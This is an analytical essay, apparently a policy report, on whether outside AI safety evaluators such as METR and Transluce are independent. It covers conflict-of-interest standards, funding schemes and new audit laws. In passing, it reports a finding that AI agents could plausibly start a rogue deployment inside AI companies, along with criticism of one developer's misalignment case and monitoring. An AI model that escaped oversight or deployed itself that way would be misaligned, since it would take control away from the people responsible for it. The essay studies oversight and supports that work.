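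Another organisation, bound by the same secrecy, could narrow the gap without making the evidence public by studying the redacted material and publishing its own estimate. If it also arrived at about two, readers would have reason to trust METR's judgement, but if it arrived at 1.3, they would know that the answer depended heavily on who made the estimate.

### How far the criticism proves independence

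METR's criticisms in these reports are specific and would be awkward for any company. It wrote that Anthropic's case against misalignment was far from adequate, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, and that a public report had understated a risk. It published the first two while Anthropic held a veto. METR would not have written these criticisms if it were wholly captured, and Anthropic would have blocked the first two if it were determined to suppress criticism.

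The estimate that Anthropic was moving twice as fast is weaker evidence of independence than the headlines made it seem. It alarms people who worry about safety, but it could also please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. An evaluator also needs little courage to publish a finding that the company's leaders already believe, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

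According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so the researchers apparently changed their minds after seeing the data. That counts in METR's favour, but Anthropic removed so much of the data that outsiders can't judge whether the change was justified.

Readers also cannot know what METR would have written if it did not need Anthropic's cooperation in the future. In Gujarat, researchers could measure the auditors' bias because a second technician could sample the same chimney. No one has made a second measurement at Anthropic. METR may have been as harsh as the evidence required, or slightly less harsh, and the published text would look much the same.

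METR has also never concluded that the risk from a model Anthropic wanted to release was high, which would be the hardest test of the new terms. It has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In each, METR criticised parts of the argument but agreed that the risk was low or very low, and Anthropic could keep using its models. Under the new terms, Anthropic couldn't veto a finding of high risk, but it could remove most of the evidence for it. The public would then have to decide whether to believe METR or the company.

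## Conflict-of-interest rules and their critics, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November 2026 assessment, so readers had to trust the people who had seen it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one of those people was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the employment question on its conflict-of-interest checklist for the assessment. The answer was correct, because the question covers only evaluators who already work for the company or a direct competitor.

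The checklist is part of AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Bak-Coleman, whose earlier study found undeclared industry ties in social media research, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an outside evaluation independent. The company under assessment must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and must clearly disclose any potential conflict relevant to a particular evaluation. The disclosure rule includes specific items on shares in AI companies and on staff who also work for a developer. AEF-1 therefore relies on disclosure, rather than prohibition, to address most of the ties that critics have raised.

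Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the large older literature on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, and about a third are self-citations. The equivalent policy for medical journals is about a page long.

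In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms it wants and makes further demands. It says frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations they embed. It would let companies redact reports only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and would set a time limit on their review so that they couldn't delay a report indefinitely. Evaluators could also speak to the company's board without going through management.

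### What METR and Transluce require of themselves

Under AEF-1, each evaluator writes its own conflict-of-interest policy, and the policies differ a good deal. The table compares METR's statements about its funding and conflicts with Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026.

| | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | Has accepted none | May accept it, including for evaluations, if it discloses this; received none in 2025 |
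| Donations from the companies' employees | Refuses them | Accepts them and publishes their share of its revenue |
| Free use of models | Accepts a significant amount, for evaluations, research and engineering | May accept it, and discloses it in research that relies on it |
| Staff with conflicts | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Staff must report conflicts; nobody who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, may evaluate its systems |

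In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. That is a large share to receive from people whose employers Transluce may have to criticise. Transluce does publish these figures, and it refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control. But the figures count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so they would leave out a former employee who left with valuable shares, or an outside investor.

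METR's refusal of employees' money is stricter and easier to check, but its test for personal conflicts is less precise. According to the policy as Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The question is sensible, but METR's own staff have to guess how the outsider would answer it.

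Brundage and colleagues had proposed firmer rules in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026, including no direct equity for lead auditors, cooling-off periods and public registers. A flat ban on equity leaves less room for argument than Transluce's bar on "significant" interests, since nobody has to decide how many shares are significant. Transluce's rule is broader in that it also covers interests held through a spouse or dependent. California passed a law in September 2026 to create a register for AI evaluators, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

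### Former employers and future ones

Bak-Coleman's first objection to AEF-1 is the most convincing. The checklist question about employment doesn't specify a time period, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or who has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer "No". Scientific journals fixed this problem long ago. *PNAS*, for instance, treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred in the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

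Besides the job talks at Anthropic, Bak-Coleman gives two other examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which assessed OpenAI and three other companies. The report's checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI's GPT-4o system card lists Hewitt as a contributor. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health.

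Neither man hid these ties, which Bak-Coleman found on their personal websites and in OpenAI's document. But readers of the evaluation shouldn't have to search those websites to learn who used to pay the two men.

The gap is more in the checklist than in the standard, because AEF-1 also imposes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, and talks about a job are plainly a potential conflict. For the job talks, Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have reported them even though the checklist question didn't require it to. The general duty apparently worked in that case, but it depends on each evaluator's judgement, whereas a checklist question that specified a date would not.

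These ties also call for different remedies. An evaluator can remove a conflict over a job offer by ending the talks or leaving the assessment. Disclosure is a poor substitute for either step, especially in a report whose best evidence readers couldn't see. Cunningham can't undo having worked at OpenAI. A former employee can sell any shares and wait a year or two before assessing the company, but the friendships and habits of thought remain, and an evaluator can only disclose them.

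There is no evidence that any of the three softened a finding. The Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment inside the companies it studied, a finding unfavourable to OpenAI.

### An evaluator with a competitor's money

AEF-1 bars the company under assessment from controlling the assessor, but doesn't expressly bar that company's competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of the four organisations OpenAI named in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

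Bak-Coleman adds that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Minority investors often have little control. The example shows that the rule permits such an arrangement, and it would be unfair to read the example as an accusation that Goodfire works for Anthropic.

A competitor's money could make an evaluator too harsh, although people usually worry about evaluators being too kind. Trials of diabetes drugs suggest this risk, since the drugs did less well when a competitor paid for the trial. Goodfire's staff will also help debug OpenAI's training runs, which creates a commercial problem because Anthropic would be very interested in the details. OpenAI can protect those secrets by contract, and it presumably knew about Anthropic's investment, which Goodfire had announced publicly.

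When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. A similar rule might suit AI evaluation. An evaluator with ties to one AI company could run experiments on a competitor's model and leave the verdict to someone without such ties, but this would work only if that person understood the experiments.

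### Spouses, relatives and donors

Bak-Coleman uses a hypothetical case to show how much the checklist misses. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to found an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the family company, his sister offers him a job. He writes a favourable report and accepts the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

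The story is a caricature, and the general duty to disclose would cover nearly all of it, but it does show an odd limit in the more specific rules. AEF-1 specifically covers direct equity held by a spouse or dependent, and Transluce's policy has much the same limit. An adult sister's shares fall outside it, even if they are worth millions and used to belong to the evaluator.

A relative's board seat can matter as well as a relative's shares. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

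This is a good answer to concerns about the formal tie, since nobody investigated a company while their spouse was on its board. But it doesn't settle how readers should treat METR's next assessment of OpenAI, when the tie will exist from the start. A rule about spouses' shares wouldn't cover a board seat. Even Transluce's policy, which counts the OpenAI Foundation as part of the developer, automatically recuses staff only for their own employment or for a financial interest. The simplest remedy is for the investigator to stay off assessments of OpenAI. METR has enough staff to manage that, though the assessments would lose one of the few outsiders who know the Hugging Face records well.

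Donors raise a similar problem less directly. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and describes billionaires who invest in the companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators. METR names many of its donors, including foundations, pooled charitable funds and people from the trading firm Jane Street, but its list doesn't show which of them own shares in AI companies. Although readers can confirm that METR takes no money from Anthropic, they can't tell whether its donors would lose money if Anthropic did badly.

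Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Doing so removes the donor's personal profit but doesn't fully remove the evaluator's interest, because a charity that owns shares in an AI company has more to give away when the company does well.

Evaluators could hardly refuse every donor with money in AI, because anyone with an ordinary pension fund probably owns a little of Google and Microsoft, and many of the people willing to pay for AI safety work made their money in technology. Asking large donors to declare large, direct stakes would be more practical. It would also help to limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from people tied to one company. Anthropic employees provided 32% of Transluce's income, which suggests such a limit would have real effects.

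### The effective altruism network

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, and some of its largest donors have made AI safety a priority. Bak-Coleman writes that many of the Forum's twelve members developed with funding from these donors and that the same people are involved in several of them. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

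Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same network with oil companies in place of AI companies, an oil-funded charity in the middle and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would not take seriously a claim that those evaluators were independent. The comparison is partly unfair, since METR's donors largely gave because they feared what AI companies were building, whereas an oil company's charity would more likely want to reassure people. But it supports Bak-Coleman's narrower point that public trust depends on how the arrangement looks as well as on how honest the people are.

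Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too closely tied to the leading AI companies, and that critics have singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism.

The two complaints seem to describe opposite biases. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to play down its risks, while someone who has spent years warning about AI has a reason to play them up. But on some questions both biases favor the same answer, as with METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The biases conflict on whether a company's safeguards work, so a critical finding on that question is probably better evidence that an evaluator can resist company pressure.

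An evaluator can't sell a belief about AI or put it aside for a year. Disclosure doesn't achieve much either, because METR's published mission already includes its concern about losing control of AI. The best remedy may be to have evaluators with different beliefs look at the same evidence. The Forum wants companies to embed several organisations, but if Bak-Coleman is right about how close its members are, they may not disagree enough for this to work.

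### Too few people without ties

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at leading AI companies are well suited to testing their models. When Miles Brundage launched AVERI, the nonprofit behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, Fortune (2026) also reported that finding enough qualified auditors was a difficulty. A blanket ban on former employees would exclude Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, who made some of the strictest proposals on conflicts.

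The argument is strong against a blanket ban and much weaker against narrower rules. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 people in the world can competently attack a filter against biological misuse, and that 36 of them have worked for one of four AI companies in the past four years, nine at each. Banning everyone who recently worked in the industry leaves 24 people to evaluate all four companies. A rule that bars people only from evaluating their former employer leaves 51 for each company. The narrower rule would let former OpenAI staff evaluate Anthropic, so it would at least need to require them to sell their OpenAI shares first.

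Scarcity also doesn't excuse weak disclosure. Adding a 48-month period to the checklist question wouldn't disqualify anyone.

The alternatives Curi describes have their own conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients and needs their business, so it has the same problem as the auditors in Gujarat. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review one another's models, but those companies have the most to gain from a rival's bad result. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. None of these is obviously more independent than METR, though a mixture of evaluators with different loyalties might be more credible than any one alone.

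The Forum had said little in direct reply to Bak-Coleman by early December. After the first essay appeared on 28 November, people involved with the Forum got in touch and pointed to AEF-1, which became the subject of the second essay five days later.

### Being invited back

Evaluators need a company's permission to see its next model, even if they have no shares, no former colleagues at the company, no job offer and no donor with a stake in AI. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address the possibility that a company could use future access to influence a current evaluation. Brundage and colleagues had likewise described evaluators as dependent on companies' goodwill.

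Disclosure adds almost nothing here, because every reader already knows that the evaluator would like to assess the company again. Recusal doesn't help either, because it only removes individuals from an assessment, and the whole organisation shares this conflict.

METR's history is some evidence that evaluators can withstand the pressure. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR far deeper access than before. A company that wanted to punish criticism would have reduced that access. However, Anthropic made that choice after the Hugging Face attack, when dropping its best-known critic would have looked very bad. METR had also agreed with the company's conclusion that the risk was low, and had said that its need for good working relationships affected the four-company pilot.

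Free use of models creates a smaller version of the same dependence. METR uses its free tokens for general research and engineering as well as for testing the companies' models. AI agents do much of the reading in its investigations, so losing the free tokens would hurt its work. Anthropic says that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. On a strict reading, METR can't meet that standard while it works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, with free use of Anthropic's models. METR could remove part of this dependence by paying for the models it uses in its other research, if its donors gave enough.

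Several proposals would weaken a company's power to punish an evaluator by not inviting it back. Adan and colleagues want written access terms that last several years and set the conditions for renewal in advance. They propose this for joint tests and access programmes, where it would help a Kenyan institute as much as an American nonprofit. They found no public record of how long Kenya's access would last or whether anyone would renew it. With a three-year agreement, an evaluator could publish a harsh report in the first year and still have access in the second, though the pressure would return as renewal approached.

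Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators to reduce the risk that one becomes captured over repeated engagements. An evaluator that must leave has less to gain from pleasing the company. But rotation didn't keep the Gujarat auditors honest, perhaps because a lenient auditor could always find work at another plant. AI evaluators may have a similar incentive to be lenient, because the few leading companies would all read an evaluator's last report before deciding whether to let it in. Rotation also discards what an evaluator has learned about a company's systems.

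In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation, including retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Such funding would keep an evaluator in business, but it wouldn't give it access to the company again. A company can drop a critic by choosing a different evaluator next time and saying that it wanted other expertise, and the critic would have no way to prove otherwise. As long as companies choose their evaluators, an evaluator can follow every rule in AEF-1 and still have this reason to be lenient.

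## Who pays, who chooses and what the law requires, 2025 to 2028

Some researchers have proposed that someone other than the company should choose evaluators and distribute their funding, so that evaluators don't worry about being invited back. Lawmakers have been more cautious. An Illinois law will require the biggest AI developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2028, but each developer will still choose its own auditor.

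### Four ways to pay an evaluator

An AI company that hires and pays its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury and two colleagues, describes how this happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate how safe their securities were, and a bank that missed the top grade at one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top grades to bundles of risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades. The US government had officially designated these agencies, so licensing evaluators does little to make them independent if they still compete to please the companies they judge.

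The problem gets worse when the evaluator has other business with the company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. The firm ignored signs of fraud when they appeared.

Philanthropic funding lets evaluators work without the company's money, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors also can't give an evaluator access to an unreleased model.

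Governments can fund evaluation on a larger scale. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put the British AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees in all. But a government can cut the budget, and taxpayers pay to check a private company's product. Kalkar and colleagues would rather charge the companies, which profit from the risky products and know the most about them.

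Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, so it wants an accurate evaluation more than a flattering one. This incentive doesn't extend to testing for harms its policies exclude. Koivula and Tlaie also think the global scale of AI risks will make insurance harder to use for AI than for cars.

The remaining option is a fund that companies pay into and a third party distributes. Brundage and colleagues didn't recommend this or any other model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few real tests.

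### A voluntary fund

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated each contribution at $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors.

Even $10 million would pay for 17 to 33 basic audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated. They counted only a few hundred people working in the field full time, so it would probably run out of qualified people before it ran out of money.

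The proposal builds on the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which combines company money with donations and was initially run by an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute. Koivula and Tlaie want the Forum to provide the first money for the new fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. They want an independent nonprofit to manage it, which would also ease the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool resources.

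The AI Safety Fund shows that rival AI companies will contribute to a shared fund. It is weaker evidence that they would accept an assessor they hadn't chosen, which is harder to achieve. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors, giving them a protected way to report interference, and penalising companies that retaliate. But no law would require companies to contribute, so a company that disliked an assessment could leave the fund and refuse the next assessor.

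### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory by law. A public authority would license or designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check AI systems against set criteria. One body would decide which organisations qualify and would review their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the companies' fees, choose an IVO for each job and pay it. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't reward IVOs for findings it liked.

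Two American schemes already work partly like this. Public companies must pay fees to the board that oversees their auditors. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and they can't choose a more lenient regulator instead.

Meta, for example, has no legal duty to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust to support the board for six years. The company can't take that money back, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

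Two of the paper's four authors work at Humane Intelligence, which might want work from such a fund. The paper's proposed rules would also bind Humane Intelligence.

### One payment through the fund

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company owes the compulsory fund $4 million for the year. The company pays before evaluators have found anything. The fee depends on how many models it has and how hard they are to assess, so the company has a reason to lobby for a low fee. Under the proposal, a publicly accountable body approves the fees and the budget, so the company would lobby that body.

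The administrator sets aside $2.5 million for evaluations and $700,000 as a reserve for repeat tests and incidents. The rest pays for new methods, public reporting and running the fund. The administrator then invites bids to test the company's filter against biological misuse.

The company can comment on the technical side of the invitation but can't vote on who wins. Its comments can still limit what the evaluation covers. For example, if the company argues that the staff who read the filter's alerts belong to a different system, and the administrator accepts this, the evaluation will miss a large part of the protection.

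Three IVOs submit plans that say what they would test and what access they need. A committee rejects any that lack the skills or security for the job, then compares the prices of the rest. The company can object to the winner only over a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification. Many experienced evaluators have worked in the industry, though, so a company with good lawyers could still often find grounds to object.

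The winner will receive $600,000 in three parts, paid after it collects its data, hands over its evidence and submits its report. It gets the same amount whether the filter passes or fails. However, the company can delay the first payment by being slow to hand over its logs, and a small nonprofit may not be able to wait. An arbitration authority can order the company to provide the logs, if the authority acts quickly enough. If the company still refuses, the IVO can report that it had insufficient evidence, so the company can't get a pass by withholding information.

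After the last payment, the company could offer the IVO a contract to repair the filter. Kalkar and colleagues would ban IVOs from selling repairs or advice to companies they evaluate. An IVO may still want the company to invite it to a separate embedded assessment, which the fund doesn't control. The reserve is the best protection against a lenient report, because it can pay a second team to repeat the work, and neither the companies nor the first team can veto that. In Gujarat, the unannounced second measurements gave the same protection.

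### The EU's code of practice

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter, quoted by Charnock and colleagues).

The company chooses its own evaluator, and Brundage and colleagues note that the duty applies only if it can find a qualified one. This could be a large exception because the field is so small. The code also sets criteria for "similarly safe" models, under which a company may not need a new outside evaluation after a minor change.

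Signing the code is voluntary, though it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and Chinese companies had not. The code should increase demand for outside evaluators, but it lets companies choose which ones to use.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The act requires audits of developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

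From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published under the Act. METR has seen such documents only because companies agreed to show them. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. These restrictions protect the company's secrets without giving it control over the auditor's conclusions.

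The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act, which largely means whether it followed its own safety framework, so a company that promises little could pass easily. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the safeguards themselves, for example by attacking a filter or a monitor. The company only has to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess whether its mitigations work.

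The Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could make the audits tougher, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor who has both the public and private versions of a risk report could arguably object if the public one makes the risk sound lower, as METR did with Anthropic's in November 2026.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may cut material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. These grounds are narrower than Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports. But the company makes the cuts itself, and state officials are entitled only to a redacted copy, so they may never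 see the evidence for a serious finding.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A published report of a violation would probably harm companies of this size more than the fine.

### California, Connecticut and Congress

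California's SB 813 sets up a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) but doesn't require anyone to use one. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the designation criteria and a procedure for suspending IVOs that don't meet them. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result, but it can't rely on the company for its operations or management. Designation doesn't give an IVO the right to enter a company or see its records. An IVO reports its methods and funding to the state each year but has no duty to publish its findings about particular companies.

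A company might still hire an auditor for legal protection. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit, but also to look for the easiest acceptable one.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering with the state, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such audits as checks of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so ordinary academic testing of a public chatbot shouldn't require registration. The auditor gives its report to the company. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register.

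Under AB 1405, auditors can't seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. In audits the law covers, that would rule out the kind of job talks that Bak-Coleman criticised in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final digest replaces both rules with a general ban on relationships that could reasonably impair independence, which leaves more to judgement.

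Connecticut chose a pilot programme in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers, and the state will have the programme evaluated, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis (2026). Participation is voluntary and the state sets the safety standards, according to Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach. BABL AI, in its coverage of an earlier act with similar provisions, gives the start date as 1 July 2027. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies whose systems pass can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. The pilot covers AI systems in use, so it may include products that the Illinois law does not cover.

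Two proposals in Congress would go further, but neither is law. Under the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, federally licensed IVOs would audit leading models twice a year and would be protected from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce.

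The June draft could change what happens in Illinois because it would override some state AI laws. A federal standard could also do so, because the Illinois law lets a company comply by meeting a federal standard that is at least as strict.

### A regulator that decides who gets access

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator, rather than the company, already decides which researchers may have internal data from a very large online platform or search engine. Applicants must show that the access they want is "necessary for, and proportionate to, the purposes of their research". They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

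If the regulator approves the application, it tells the platform to provide the data. The platform can object and offer other data instead, but the regulator decides whether the alternative is good enough. The academics who studied the 2020 US election with Meta had no such regulator to turn to when the company refused a request on privacy grounds.

This right covers few AI products. It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot belongs to a very large platform or search engine, or counts as one itself. It does not cover unreleased models or the agents a company uses for its own research. The scheme also gives researchers data, whereas testing a safeguard usually requires interacting with a running system.

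Kalkar and colleagues would apply the procedure to AI evaluation. Before testing, an IVO would write down what access it needs, and the body that designated it would judge whether the request was proportionate. If the company still objected, an arbitration authority would make the final decision.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Guaranteed access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
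| EU code of practice | The company | Left to the company | Depends on the type of evaluation | Left largely to the company |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company, regardless of the result | Everything reasonably necessary | A summary and a report redacted by the company |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an evaluation | Usually the company, regardless of the result | None | The state's criteria for IVOs |
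| Digital Services Act | Researchers apply and a regulator approves them | The researchers' own funders | Data the regulator considers necessary | The research results |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | The fund administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | What the IVO needs, with binding arbitration | A statement of the result and its limits |

### Objections to licensed evaluators

Licensed evaluators may still serve the companies' interests. Kalkar and colleagues accept that few people are qualified and that some of them work for the companies. They would license an IVO only for particular kinds of work and withdraw the licence if its work was poor. The licensing body would check a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints.

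Those checks would make careless or dishonest work riskier, but they do little about a shared outlook. If only two organisations can test a biological filter, the licensing body can't easily suspend either. Companies may also influence the criteria, since California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. The state needs these engineers' knowledge, but it will have to make sure they don't set the criteria themselves.

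Cost could keep small groups out, because a licence may require secure offices, certified staff and a lot of paperwork. Kalkar and colleagues would adjust the requirements to an organisation's size, so a small one might submit written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of having a compliance department. Small groups could also bid jointly or work as subcontractors, and part of the fund would support newcomers. This would give civil society groups a better chance than an unpaid placement inside a company, though they would still need funding to prepare bids.

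The laws may also do too little about everyday harms. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people one at a time would probably fall outside that definition. Both federal proposals also focus on catastrophes.

Kalkar and colleagues would decide what to evaluate based on how people use a system. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening would need an IVO. But the organisation using the model often can't supply the evidence. When Michigan's state auditors examined an automated unemployment system, the agency that ran it depended on an outside developer for the data and couldn't give them complete records on time. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make developers share information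 with whoever evaluates the finished product.

The current laws are too narrow, but a few hundred specialists can't examine every AI hiring tool and school tutor. New evaluators who know employment or education would help, since much of that work doesn't require expertise in bioweapons. Lawmakers would still have to choose which uses to cover first.

The hardest objection to answer is that the science of testing is too weak to support licences. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's work. The British AI Security Institute, which would not have to pay licence fees, has similar doubts about certification.

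Kalkar and colleagues largely agree about the science, and propose phasing in requirements as researchers validate better methods. Until then, a licence would confirm an organisation's expertise and record-keeping, and the organisation would have to state in its reports when no reliable test exists. They also suggest hiding practice cases among evaluators' ordinary work to measure how well they perform when they don't know they are being tested.

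Timing is another weakness. Leading companies release a new model about every two months, so around six could appear between one Illinois audit and the next. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to a particular version and use, and requiring a new review after an update. That would make the findings more accurate but add work for a field already short of people.

The Chamber's concern is reasonable, because a weak audit can do harm if a court or a customer takes it as proof of safety. But the concern is a better argument for making modest claims about audit results than for waiting until the tests mature, because companies already rely on the same tests when they decide what to release.
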